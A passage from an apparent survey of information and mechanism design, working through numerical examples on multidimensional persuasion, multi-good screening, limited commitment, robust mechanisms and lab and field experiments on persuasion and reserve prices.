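Suppose a reviewer describes laptops by speed and battery life, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and buyers care about the expected value of both. A state is now a point in a square. In *The Extreme Points of Fusions*, Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2024) show that an extreme point with finitely many posterior means still has a simple structure. It divides the states into convex regions, meaning that each region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each region has at most one more posterior mean than there are dimensions.

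In one dimension, the regions are intervals with at most two posterior means each, as in bi-pooling. In the square, a region can have up to three, at the corners of a triangle. With four, the reviewer could adjust their probabilities without changing the average. If the four were at the corners of a smaller square, for example, the reviewer could move a little probability from one diagonal pair to the other, or the reverse. The original signal would then be a mixture of the two altered ones.

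When such a signal is the only optimum for some payoff that doesn't change too abruptly, its regions fit into a *power diagram*. To draw one, the reviewer chooses some points, called sites, and gives each a weight. Each state joins the site for which

(distance to the site)² − weight

is smallest. With sites at (¼, ¼) and (¾, ¾) and equal weights, the border is the line on which speed and battery life add up to 1. Adding 0.5 to the first site's weight moves the border outwards to the line where they add up to 1.5. A diagram with five sites has only 15 numbers to choose, so the reviewer can search over these diagrams directly.

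The borders are straight because the price function is made of planes, and two planes cross along a straight line. Each group of states that share a message has its own plane, and the price at every point is the highest of these planes. Kleiner and colleagues leave open whether this structure holds for every unique optimum that also reveals some states exactly.

### Selling several goods

When a seller has two or more goods, however, the extreme points are harder to use. *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening* (Lahr and Niemeyer, 2024) shows that they are so numerous that almost any menu has one arbitrarily close to it.

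With one good, every menu is an average of posted prices, so a menu that contains a lottery is never an extreme point.

With two goods, each offer consists of two probabilities and a payment, so the menu can be drawn as a three-dimensional solid with offers at its corners. If no four offers lie in the same plane, all its faces are triangles. Suppose this menu were the average of two others. Their matching faces would have sides parallel to its own, and because a triangle's angles fix its proportions, each matching face would be a scaled copy. Neighbouring triangles share a side, so all the faces of each menu must have the same scale, making each menu a larger or smaller copy of the original. If the original reaches the limits of what the seller can offer, such copies can't average to it, so it is an extreme point. Slightly changing the offers is enough to break up any four that share a plane.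 This is the idea behind Lahr and Niemeyer's proof, which builds on David Gale's work from 1954.

The richness remains when the seller cares only about revenue. With two or more goods, every menu that satisfies the truth-telling and participation constraints is arbitrarily close to one that is uniquely optimal for some distribution of values. This includes menus with thousands of lotteries, so no general theorem can show that optimal menus are short or avoid lotteries. An economist also can't use the seller's menu to test whether she is maximising revenue without knowing what she believes about buyers' values.

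Simple menus may still do well. If a buyer's values for two goods are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the seller's revenue is:

| Menu | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Each good for 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Both goods together for 0.816 | 0.544 |
| Either good for 0.667, or both for 0.862 | 0.549 |

The last menu is optimal, and selling only the pair earns 99% as much.

The same difficulty affects delegation. Lahr and Niemeyer let an agent choose among lotteries over several alternatives. With three alternatives, a uniquely optimal menu has at most three options. With four or more, uniquely optimal menus can approximate any menu that meets two mild conditions on what it includes. Delegation and persuasion share a constraint set only in one dimension. Kleiner and colleagues explain that in several dimensions, the extreme points of the delegation set are dense, while those of the persuasion set stay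 simple.

Extra structure can make these problems simpler. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (2021) finds that when preferences are positively correlated across dimensions, it may be best to screen on only one dimension. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) describes the extreme points of allocation rules in problems with several agents, where the rules must be increasing but needn't come from a convex function.

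### Pairing states when the mean isn't enough

Even with a single dimension, the sender may need to know more than the posterior mean, because her payoff from an action can depend on the state or the receiver may weigh some states more than others. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, prove that she never needs to pool more than two states in one message if the receiver chooses a number and his expected payoff has a single peak in that number whatever he believes.

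At that peak, his expected marginal payoff is zero, and this one equation determines his action. Suppose a message pools states 0, 0.3 and 0.9, all equally likely, and he chooses the mean, 0.4. The sender can split the message in two. One pools all of state 0 with four-fifths of state 0.9, and the other pools all of state 0.3 with the remaining fifth of state 0.9. Both have a mean of 0.4, so his action doesn't change.

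The sender can also adjust the split. Suppose a shop's products have quality 0, 1/2 or 1, with equal probability, and the share of customers who buy equals expected quality. The shop earns a commission of 1 on each sale of a quality-0 product and nothing on the others. If it reveals nothing, half of customers buy and it earns 1/6, or 0.167. It earns the same if it reveals quality 1/2 and pools qualities 0 and 1, because expected quality is still 1/2 after either message.

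Now the shop moves a quarter of the worst products into the message for quality 1/2. Expected quality falls to 0.4 in that message and rises to 4/7 in the other. Three-quarters of the worst products sell 57% of the time, and the other quarter sell 40% of the time. The shop earns 0.176, which is the maximum to three decimal places.

Kolotilin and colleagues give a "twist condition" under which some such adjustment always helps, so every optimal signal reveals states individually or pools them in pairs. The condition fails when the sender's payoff depends only on the posterior mean. In that case, upper censorship can still be optimal, and splitting its pool into pairs gives the sender the same payoff.

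Without a single peak, limiting each message to two possible states can hurt the sender. Suppose a ruler has three castles, one of them undefended, and an enemy can attack any two. If every message leaves at most two castles in doubt, the enemy always finds the undefended one. If the ruler says nothing, the enemy finds it only two-thirds of the time.

The sender now faces a matching problem, choosing which states to pair and in what proportions. This connects it to *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. The standard transport problem takes both distributions as fixed, whereas here the prior fixes only the distribution of states and the sender chooses the distribution of actions, subject to obedience.

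She can again check a guess with prices. Let V(y, x) be her payoff from action y in state x, u(y, x) the receiver's marginal payoff, and c(y) the value to her of relaxing obedience at y. The price of every state must satisfy

p(x) ≥ V(y, x) + c(y) u(y, x) for every action y,

with equality wherever her signal leads to action y in state x. When only the posterior mean matters, c(y) is the slope of her payoff, and the right-hand side is the tangent used earlier.

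Kolotilin and colleagues also find conditions under which riskier pairs should lead to higher actions, as in the shop's case. This pattern appears in some models of bank stress tests, where the regulator pools the weakest banks it wants to save with the strongest ones, then slightly less weak banks with slightly less strong ones. At one extreme, the sender pairs all the states from the outside in and reveals only one state in the middle.

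### Choosing a method

A designer who can list every pair of state and action should solve the exact programme. Sampling makes sense only when there are too many states to list. For ten stocks and ε = 0.1, the formula in Dughmi and Xu's proof gives a sample size of about 1.5 billion, far more than the 59,049 states of the full problem. The formula covers the worst case, so she can try a much smaller sample and use fresh draws to estimate how much the receiver would gain by disobeying.

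Before accepting an approximation, the sender should look for structure that allows an exact solution. If the actions are interchangeable, she can reduce the problem to a few numbers. If she doesn't know the receiver's type, she can check whether it is practical to ask him for it and to keep the signals on the menu separate. If he chooses a single number and his payoff has one peak, she can limit her search to pairs of states.

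When the best rule is too complicated to find or use, it makes sense for a designer to consider only a simpler class, such as bundle prices, power diagrams with five sites, or signals that treat each action separately. Any feasible solution to the dual problem gives an upper bound on the payoff from the best rule, and so limits how much she can be giving up. For a seller of several goods, Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos used transport theory to prove that the lowest such bound equals the maximum revenue, and Kleiner and Manelli (2019), in *Strong Duality in Monopoly Pricing*, gave a shorter proof by linear programming. If the revenue from her best bundle price is within 1% of a dual bound, it is also within 1% of the maximum, so she can stop searching even if she never finds the optimal menu.

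## When promises or priors cannot be relied on

The solutions so far assume that the designer keeps to her rule after learning the facts, and that she and the agent share a prior. But a seller may later cut her price or exploit what a buyer has revealed, a prosecutor may misreport a disappointing result, and either may be wrong about the prior.

### A seller who can't promise to hold her price

The buyer again values the good at 1 or 3 with equal probability, but the seller now has two periods in which to sell it, after which it is worthless. Both sides value a gain in the second period at 0.8 times the same gain in the first. If the seller could commit to her prices, she would charge 3 in both periods and earn an expected 1.5.

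Without commitment, this plan fails. If every high-value buyer bought at once, an unsold good would prove that the value was 1, and the seller would cut the price to 1. A high-value buyer who waited for the cut would gain 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so he buys at once only if the price is at most 1.4. The seller then earns

½ × 1.4 + ½ × 0.8 × 1 = 1.1.

She can do better by learning less. Suppose the buyer reports his value to a machine. If he reports 3, the machine sells him the good for 3 with probability 1/2, and otherwise it does nothing. The seller sees only whether a sale took place. After no sale, the probability that his value is 3 is ¼ ÷ ¾ = 1/3. At that belief, a price of 3 and a price of 1 both earn 1 on average, so she is willing to keep charging 3. The high-value buyer gains nothing by waiting, and she earns

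¼ × 3 + 0.8 × ¼ × 3 = 1.35.

A posted price of 3 gives the same result if half of the high-value buyers hold out until the second period.

Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, generalise this idea. The usual revelation principle breaks down when the designer can commit only to the current period's mechanism, because an agent who reports honestly gives her information that she will use against him later. They prove that she can still restrict her search to mechanisms in which the agent reports his type truthfully and she learns only a posterior belief about it. What happens in the current period depends only on this belief. The mechanism must satisfy the usual truth-telling and participation constraints, and whatever the designer does next must be her best choice given the belief. A mechanism therefore determines both who gets the good and what the designer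 learns. Choosing what she learns is an information design problem in which the designer is the sender and her future self is the receiver.

### Drawing the seller's envelope

The two-period sale reduces to finding a concave envelope, as in the prosecutor's problem. The low-value buyer's virtual value is 1 − 2 = −1, because serving him means leaving a surplus of 2 to an equally likely high-value buyer. If the mechanism leaves the seller with belief μ that the value is 3, selling immediately contributes 3μ − (1 − μ) to revenue. Waiting contributes 0.8 × 3μ if μ is at least 1/3, because she will then charge 3. If μ is lower, she will charge 1, and waiting contributes only 0.8 × [3μ − (1 − μ)].

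| Belief that the value is 3 | Sell now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 |

Her prior is 1/2. The best split puts probability 3/4 on a belief of 1/3 and 1/4 on a belief of 1, which earns ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 3 = 1.35, the most any mechanism can earn. Learning everything would earn 1.1, and learning nothing 1.2. The jump at 1/3 corresponds to the judge's threshold for conviction.

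The seller's present and future interests conflict because she evaluates them with different beliefs. The virtual value of −1 is based on the original odds in both periods, since those are the odds at which she leaves surplus to high-value buyers. In the second period, she uses her updated odds and ignores the effect of a price cut on what she could have charged earlier.

The deadline helps the seller because she cannot cut the price again after the second period. In *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, Doval and Skreta (2019) prove that without a deadline, a sequence of posted prices is optimal when the buyer has two possible values. With the numbers above, she charges 1.4 and then 1, and earns 1.1. If she can change the price so often that the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting, the opening price falls almost to 1, as Ronald Coase's 1972 conjecture about durable goods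 suggests. The paper also finds that with two periods and a continuous range of values, rationing can earn her strictly more than posted prices.

### Adding constraints to a persuasion problem

The seller's information problem has constraints that the prosecutor's lacked, because the buyer must be willing to take part and to report honestly. In *Constrained Information Design*, Doval and Skreta extend a method of Maël Le Treust and Tristan Tomala to any finite number of such constraints. Suppose there are N states, and the designer wants to maximise the average of f(μ) over posterior beliefs μ, subject to K requirements of the form

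average of gₖ(μ) ≥ γₖ.

The sender can treat each constraint as an extra coordinate beside the belief and take the concave envelope in the larger space. This gives the limit of N + K messages mentioned earlier, where K counts only the constraints that bind.

She can also give each requirement a multiplier tₖ, add tₖgₖ(μ) to her payoff and draw an ordinary envelope. She may still need more than N messages. An ordinary envelope needs at most N beliefs, but at the right multipliers several splits may reach it, and she may have to combine them to meet the requirements.

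Suppose the judge will listen to the prosecutor only if her investigation leads him to the right verdict at least 80% of the time. With a weight of 1 on accuracy, her adjusted payoff is 1 − μ when he acquits and 1 + μ when he convicts. The envelope is the line 1 + μ, which the payoff touches at 0 and everywhere from 1/2 to 1. Her old investigation, which produces beliefs of 0 and 0.5, reaches the envelope, but the judge is right only 70% of the time. An investigation that produces beliefs of 0 and 0.6 also reaches the envelope, and it makes him right exactly 80% of the time, with a conviction rate of 50%.

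When the designer can use payments, the limit on messages often falls below N + K. In a sale without long-term commitment, N beliefs are enough if the only binding constraints are the standard ones, which are the lowest type's participation and each type's temptation to report the next type down; the two-period sale, for example, used two beliefs.

### A sender who can't bind herself

If the prosecutor can claim any result she likes without penalty, her report is *cheap talk*. She would always make whichever claim brought the most convictions, so in equilibrium every claim she makes must lead to conviction equally often. At least one claim must leave the judge's belief at or below 0.3, where he acquits, so he acquits after every claim. The conviction rate falls from 60% to zero.

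Cheap talk can convey something when interests are closer, a case Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1, a client wants his decision to match it, and his adviser wants a decision 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual decision and the preferred one. An adviser who could commit would reveal everything, for an average loss of 0.01. Without commitment, she can credibly say only whether the state is above 0.3, because a more detailed report would give her a reason to exaggerate. The client then chooses 0.15 or 0.65. At a state of 0.3 she is indifferent between the two, because her preferred decision of 0.4 is halfway between them. Her average loss rises to about 0.041.

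*Verifiable disclosure* lies between cheap talk and commitment, because the sender can withhold evidence but not forge it. A prosecutor who already knows the truth and can prove guilt does so whenever the defendant is guilty. The judge infers innocence from her silence, and the conviction rate is 30%.

If the judge sees the prosecutor order a test and she privately learns only its result, she still wins a conviction 60% of the time. Hiding a "no match" doesn't help her, because the judge can infer it from her silence. Being able to repeat the test secretly hurts her. Her best test matches 3/7 of innocent defendants, but if she can run it twice with independent errors and show only a match, she can produce one for 67% of them. A match then raises the judge's belief in guilt only to 0.39, so he acquits.

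### When private messages leak

A sender with several receivers also relies on them not to share her messages. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives the example of a seller who privately recommends a product to three buyers. The easy-going buyer follows her recommendations if she recommends bad products to him at no more than the rate at which she recommends good ones. The cautious buyer's limit is half that rate, and the sceptic's is a thousandth of it. The seller earns k − ½√k from selling k units.

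With private messages, she recommends a good product to everyone. She recommends a bad one always to the easy-going buyer, half the time to the cautious buyer, and one time in a thousand to the sceptic. A bad product then earns about 0.90 on average. But if the sceptic shows the others his message, "don't buy" proves that the product is bad, and the average falls to 0.002.

The seller can fix this by sending some discouraging messages about good products too. With a good product, she tosses a separate coin for each buyer to decide whether to recommend it. With a bad one, she makes each combination of recommendations a quarter as likely as with a good one, and otherwise recommends it to no one. A single leaked message then no longer proves anything, and buyers still follow her advice no matter who leaks. She now earns about 0.22 from a bad product, but she recommends good products less often.

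If each receiver may see up to k leaked messages, this method preserves at least a share (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹ of the best private payoff. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the share can shrink this fast when each extra buyer is worth more than the last. With n receivers, a number of leaks proportional to log n can then make private messages no better than public ones. When each extra buyer is worth less than the last, the sender can keep a share of order 1/k.

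That protection greatly reduces the seller's payoff because it covers any pattern of leaks. If one randomly chosen buyer shows his message to the rest, the seller can always tell the sceptic not to buy. The sceptic's message then carries no information, and the seller keeps about two-thirds of the private payoff on bad products.

### A wrong prior

A small error in the prior usually costs a seller little, because revenue changes slowly with price near its peak. Suppose she believes that values are uniform between 0 and 1 and charges 1/2, but they are actually uniform between 0 and 0.9. She earns 0.222, compared with 0.225 at the best price of 0.45.

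The prosecutor has no such cushion. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, as she believes, but the judge's own prior is 0.29. Her best investigation flags all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. After a "convict" signal, his belief in guilt is

0.29 ÷ (0.29 + 0.71 × 3/7) ≈ 0.488,

so he acquits, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. Any prior below 0.3 has the same effect, however small the gap.

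The prosecutor can protect herself by building slack into the obedience constraint. To persuade every judge whose prior is at least α, she flags a share α/(1 − α) of the innocent, which gives a conviction rate of 0.3 + 0.7α/(1 − α).

| Lowest prior at which the judge convicts | Innocent flagged | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 42.9% | 60.0% |
| 0.29 | 40.8% | 58.6% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% | 53.3% |
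| 0.20 | 25.0% | 47.5% |

Near 0.3, each percentage point by which the prosecutor lowers the prior she plans for reduces the conviction rate by about 1.4 percentage points. If she thinks the judge's prior is either 0.3 or 0.25, she should plan for 0.25 whenever its probability is above 1/9.

Pricing can be just as fragile. If the high-value buyer in the two-value example values the good at 2.99 instead of 3, a price of 3 never sells. In *Robust Robustness*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) trace the problem to rules fitted exactly to a single value or belief that has positive probability. If values are spread continuously, few buyers have values close to the price, so a small error loses few sales. Likewise, a sender facing many receivers with continuously distributed thresholds loses only a few of them to a small error.

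Planning for the worst case doesn't automatically remove this fragility. Ball and Kattwinkel consider a seller who knows only the median value, λ. The most revenue she can guarantee is λ/2, by setting a price of λ, but if the true median is slightly lower, she may sell nothing. They recommend planning for every distribution within a fixed distance of those she considers possible. The guarantee then changes continuously with that distance.

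### Planning for the worst information

A seller may know how values are distributed but not what buyers have learned about them. *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025) defines a mechanism's *guarantee* as the lowest revenue it can produce, whatever the buyers know and whichever equilibrium they play. Finding the guarantee is an information design problem in which an imaginary adversary minimises revenue by recommending actions to the buyers, subject to obedience constraints. The seller chooses the mechanism with the highest guarantee.

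They also define the *potential* of an information structure as the most that the designer can earn, using any mechanism, from agents who have that information. Finding the potential is an ordinary mechanism design problem with truth-telling constraints. No mechanism's guarantee can exceed any information structure's potential. If the designer finds a mechanism whose guarantee equals the potential of some information structure, she knows that the guarantee is the highest possible.

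With one buyer and uniform values between 0 and 1, Roesler and Szentes's buyer-optimal signal has a potential of 0.204. A price of 1/2 guarantees the seller no revenue. If the buyer learns only whether the value is in the top 1%, then 99% of the time the buyer expects a value of 0.495 and refuses. A price of 1/4 guarantees only 0.125, because a buyer whose value is in the bottom half may learn just enough to expect slightly less than 1/4 and refuse.

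*Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation* (2016) shows that a random price can reach the upper limit. For uniform values, the seller draws a price p between 0.204 and 0.715 with density 0.80/p. A buyer whose posterior mean w is in that range pays 0.80 × (w − 0.204) on average, because the price p cancels the 1/p in the density. Revenue therefore rises linearly with w, and the adversary gains nothing by merging or splitting messages within the range.

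The guarantee can be checked by capping w at 0.715 in this formula, which gives a concave function of w that never exceeds the buyer's actual average payment. The average of this function is lowest, at 0.204, when the posterior means are as spread out as possible, which happens when buyers know their exact values.

| What buyers learn | Price 1/2 | Price 1/4 | Random price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their exact value | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.220 |
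| Only whether it is in the top 1% | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| The buyer-optimal signal | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| The worst signal for that pricing rule | 0 | 0.125 | 0.204 |

The seller gives up 0.03 if buyers turn out to know their values. For a seller of several goods, *Multi-Dimensional Screening* (2021) finds that a random price for the whole bundle gives the best revenue guarantee in its model. This guarantee again equals her revenue under the buyer-optimal signal.

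Bergemann and colleagues' lower limit of 0.486 for an auction with five bidders is a similar guarantee, but for a fixed auction and a restricted set of signals. Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design With Common Values*, let the seller choose the auction too, for a good that is worth the same to everyone. Suppose it is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the best auction for two bidders, each names a number of at least zero. If the numbers add up to at least 2.67, each bidder's probability of winning is his share of the total. Otherwise, it is his number divided by 2.67, and the seller may keep the good. The total payment depends only on the sum of the numbers, and the bidders split it in proportion to their numbers, so either can name zero and pay nothing.

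Under the worst information for the seller, bidders receive independent signals, and the good's expected value grows exponentially with the sum of these signals until the bidders are sure it is worth 1. Up to that point, every bidder's virtual value is zero, so selling to any of them adds nothing to revenue. When the good's average value is 0.5, the auction guarantees revenue of 0.253 with two bidders, 0.332 with five and about 0.46 with a hundred. The guarantee approaches 0.5 as the number of bidders grows, unlike that of a first-price auction.

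Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, address the general problem with two linear programmes. One gives a lower bound on the best guarantee, and the other gives an upper bound on the lowest potential. For a class of auctions with several goods, the two bounds converge to the same value.

Their survey also applies the method to trade between two parties. Suppose a seller values a good at 0 or 3 with equal probability, and the buyer always values it at 1 more than she does. If only the seller knows her value, they can still trade when it is 0, which is half the time. Under the worst information, almost no trade takes place in any mechanism without an outside subsidy, although both know that every trade would create a gain of 1.

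## What laboratory and field tests show

Experiments with students and with real auctions show that people usually respond in the direction the two theories predict, but seldom by the predicted amount. Persuasion is the harder theory to test. A bidder in a second-price auction only has to bid his value, but in a persuasion experiment the prosecutor must see the benefit of committing to a plan, and the judge must update by Bayes's rule and then convict when he is exactly indifferent.

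### How much senders reveal

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, turned the courtroom example into a laboratory game. An urn holds two blue balls and one red, and the receiver earns $2 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. The sender earns $2 whenever the guess is red. She first announces a plan for how often she will send each message for each colour. She then sees the ball and can secretly revise the plan. The message comes from the announced plan with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise, so ρ measures her commitment. The game is cheap talk at ρ = 0 and Bayesian persuasion at ρ = 1.

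Some senders could lie about the colour, while others could only withhold it. According to the 2019 draft of the paper, 384 New York University undergraduates took part in 24 sessions. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

The table gives the average correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a Bayesian receiver would make. It is 0 if the messages are useless to him and 1 if they reveal everything.

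| Commitment ρ | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed | Can only withhold: predicted | Can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment should make a sender who can lie more informative, because it makes her believable. It should make a sender who can only withhold information less informative. With full commitment, the withholding sender's best plan is to stay silent about every red ball and half the blue ones, so that silence is just enough to persuade the receiver. Both observed changes were in the predicted direction, but the rise was 68% of the predicted size and the fall only 26%.

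With full commitment, theory predicts the same correlation under both rules, but the observed correlation was 0.34 when senders could lie and 0.77 when they could only withhold. Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders plan as if they had no commitment. At ρ = 80%, about 30% of the strategies of senders who could lie were to say "red" whatever the ball's color, both in the announced plan and after seeing the ball. Among senders who could only withhold, 33% of strategies revealed every red ball at both stages. The same mistake therefore makes messages less informative when senders can lie and more informative when they can only withhold. An aversion to lying can't explain the gap, because it would make senders who can lie more informative.

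The senders who could lie probably revealed more than the correlation suggests, since it treats a message that leaves the receiver's belief just below 1/2 as worthless. With full commitment, a Bayesian receiver's belief in red would have averaged 0.53 when the ball was red and 0.23 when it was blue. The theory predicts 0.50 and 0.25, so by this measure these senders revealed slightly more than predicted.

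The difficulty of the task may also contribute, since a sender has to set several probabilities at once. Fréchette and colleagues report that senders in an earlier experiment by Quyen Nguyen picked from a short list of ready-made plans, and that a large share chose well given how receivers behaved.

### Recommendations that leave people nearly indifferent

Receivers took the level of commitment into account. When ρ was 100%, they guessed red more often if the announced plan gave stronger support to a "red" message. When ρ was 20%, they largely ignored the plan.

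Most receivers, however, behaved as if they had a personal threshold for switching, and these thresholds varied instead of all being a belief of 1/2. A sender facing such receivers still persuades some of them if her message is slightly too weak, and she persuades more by making it stronger. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the best plan for a sender who could lie and had full commitment would have had a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. Under that plan, she says "red" for about 37% of blue balls, rather than half, and leaves a Bayesian receiver 57% sure that the ball is red. For a sender who could only withhold information, the best correlation was 0.75, which leaves him 71% sure after silence.

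These senders would have earned more from full disclosure than from no disclosure, and the most from partial disclosure. The main qualitative result of persuasion theory therefore holds, but the exact solution leaves the receiver indifferent between following the sender's recommendation and ignoring it, which is too little reason to follow it.

People don't always follow a recommendation, even when they would gain much more on average by following it. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which a seller recommends every high-quality good and a randomly assigned share of the low-quality ones. In one set of games, buyers knew what a good product was worth and would have gained on average even if they bought everything. Sales rose from 61% of rounds when the seller was honest to 81% when the seller recommended everything, which was 52% of the increase that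 Bayesian buyers would have produced. The sellers were not committed to a recommendation rule, so buyers who had learned from bad purchases had reason to be wary.

### Receivers who don't follow Bayes's rule

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows that a sender can still use a concave envelope when the receiver updates incorrectly, if his mistaken belief depends only on his prior and the correct Bayesian belief. For each correct belief, the sender works out what the receiver will actually believe and do, and plots her payoff against the correct belief. Correct beliefs still average to the prior, so the height of the envelope at the prior is again her best payoff.

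Suppose the judge's prior is 0.3 and he convicts at a belief of 0.5, but he moves only 80% as far from his prior as he should. The prosecutor then needs evidence that justifies a belief of 0.55, because 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. If she flags all the guilty and just enough of the innocent, the conviction rate is 0.3/0.55, or about 55%. The table compares him with a Bayesian judge and with one who moves 25% too far:

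| How far the judge moves | Correct belief needed | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the right distance | 0.55 | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| The right distance | 0.50 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 125% of the right distance | 0.46 | 65.2% | 64.8% |

The judge who overreacts does worse than if he ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone, which would make him right 70% of the time. The obedience constraint prevents this for a Bayesian judge, but a judge who misreads evidence may be willing to obey even when obeying makes him worse off.

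The revelation principle also needs an extra condition, which is that merging two messages that lead to the same action must not change that action. The merged message produces a correct belief between the original two. All three judges still take the same action at that belief, because each convicts whenever the correct belief is above some threshold. A receiver with more complicated errors may not, and the sender may then need several messages for one action.

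A sender can also release information in stages. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find that this often helps the sender when receivers move only part of the way to the correct belief, though it never helps with a Bayesian receiver. The judge who moves 80% of the way still puts the chance of guilt at 6% after a report that proves innocence. In those cases, the prosecutor can order a second test that flags all the guilty and 4% of the innocent. A flag raises the judge's estimate to 50%, enough to convict, so the overall conviction rate rises from 54.5% to 56.4%.

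### Paying people or informing them

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's payoff was 0.6 whether she used the best investigation or paid the judge for each conviction. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), in *Incentives or Persuasion?*, tested this kind of parallel by having principals influence agents' choices with money in one task and with information in the other. Principals did better with information, because agents held out for more when offered money than when the principal could only inform them. Fréchette and colleagues note that the senders' average strategies were close to equilibrium, but that the design was very simple and built some of the equilibrium behaviour into the task. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how agents respond than about whether senders could find the best plan unaided.

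Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a congestion problem. In the experiment, 170 students at Georgia State University played in groups of five, choosing between two boxes. Box A paid 30 or 10 points with equal probability. Box B paid 30 − 5X points, where X was the number of people who chose it. After ten rounds, half the students faced a tax of 5 points on Box B for ten more rounds, while the other half received private recommendations. If A was worth 30, all five were advised to choose A. If it was worth 10, two chosen at random were advised to choose B and the rest A. These recommendations would maximise the group's total payoff if everyone followed them.

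| Average number choosing B | Predicted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, A worth 30 | 1 | 1.85 | 1.33 |
| Tax, A worth 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Recommendations, A worth 30 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.28 |
| Recommendations, A worth 10 | 2 | 1.73 | 2.49 |

The tax brought behaviour closer to its predicted level, but that doesn't show that it helped the group more. Lu reports average group payoffs of 95.7 with the tax and 87.3 with recommendations, out of a possible 110. Those figures conflict with the paper's payoff formula and its data on how many people chose B. If tax revenue counts as part of the group's payoff, the formula and data imply about 100 points under either policy and about 97 before. When A was worth 10, the group did best with two people in B. The tax left too few people there and the recommendations brought in too many, and both errors reduced the group's payoff by similar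 amounts.

Lu attributes the overcrowding to strategic gambling by people who were told "A" but chose B in the hope that others would obey. If everyone else had obeyed, someone told "A" could expect 22.5 points from A and 21.25 from B, which gave him little reason to obey. Someone told "B" gained 10 points by obeying. Yet obedience was 73% for "A" and 81% for "B", a small difference given how unequal the incentives were. Given what the others actually did, people who chose B after being told "A" earned only about 17.7 points on average, nearly 5 fewer than they could expect from A. Mistakes or a dislike of Box A's risk may therefore explain their choice better than strategy does. The paper also contradicts itself about whether players could see A's value before choosing. If they could, the recommendations gave them no new information about it.

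In these two experiments, information worked better when the principal was trying to influence a single agent's decision. When five people's choices interfered with one another, the tax had the more predictable effect, because participants didn't have to infer the state or the others' advice from a message. The results don't establish that either information or incentives are more dependable in general.

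### Reserve prices in advertising auctions

In *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009) tested Myerson's theory in Yahoo's auctions for advertisements beside search results. They adapted the theory to these auctions and used it to set new reserve prices for a randomly selected group, while a control group kept the old reserve of 10 cents. Revenue rose substantially after the new reserves took effect.

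The experiment supports the theory's practical advice, since the calculated reserves beat a uniform low reserve. It doesn't show that the calculated reserves were optimal, because that would require comparing them with slightly higher and lower ones.

Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, found that reserves raised a publisher's revenue from auctioning advertising space on its pages by 32%. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports a gain of 35% over a reserve of zero. In the earlier examples with uniform values, the best reserve adds 25% with two bidders and less than 1% with five, so a gain of a third is plausible if few advertisers compete for each space or if their values are very unequal.

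Advertisers also raised their bids when the reserve went up. In the standard model of a second-price auction, the reserve doesn't affect bids. Choi and Mela attribute the increase to advertisers wanting to show their advertisement some minimum number of times. A higher reserve shuts them out of cheap spaces, so they bid more for the rest to reach that minimum. If so, a publisher who treats each auction separately will miscalculate the best reserve, even though she is right to set one.

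### Condition reports in used-car auctions

Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism*, randomised the release of quality information in wholesale car auctions, where dealers buy their stock. In nine of the weeks listed in their online appendix, the auctioneer released condition reports for 2,528 inspected cars and withheld them for 2,374.

Disclosing the reports raised revenue, and both good and bad news increased competition. The abstract of the 2010 draft, *The Effect of Information on Auction Outcomes*, adds that the gains were largest for the cars with the lowest and highest grades. If the reports had only corrected dealers' estimates of a car's worth, bad news should have lowered prices.

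Tadelis and Zettelmeyer argue that the reports matched dealers to cars. Suppose a budget dealer would pay 6 for a poor car and 8 for a good one, while a luxury dealer would pay 2 for the poor car and 12 for the good one. If dealers can't tell in advance which sale to attend, each car may draw one dealer of each kind, and the price is the lower of their two values, which is 2 for the poor car and 8 for the good one. With reports, both budget dealers go to the poor car and both luxury dealers go to the good one, so the prices rise to 6 and 12.

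This result points in the same direction as the earlier example of five bidders, where full disclosure earned more than no disclosure. In the model behind that example, the seller should also pool the highest values, but the experiment doesn't test this because it only compared releasing a report with withholding it. The same report also went to every dealer, whereas in the model each bidder privately learns about his own value. The model also fixes the number of bidders, so it leaves out the effect that Tadelis and Zettelmeyer consider most important.

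### Where direct tests are missing

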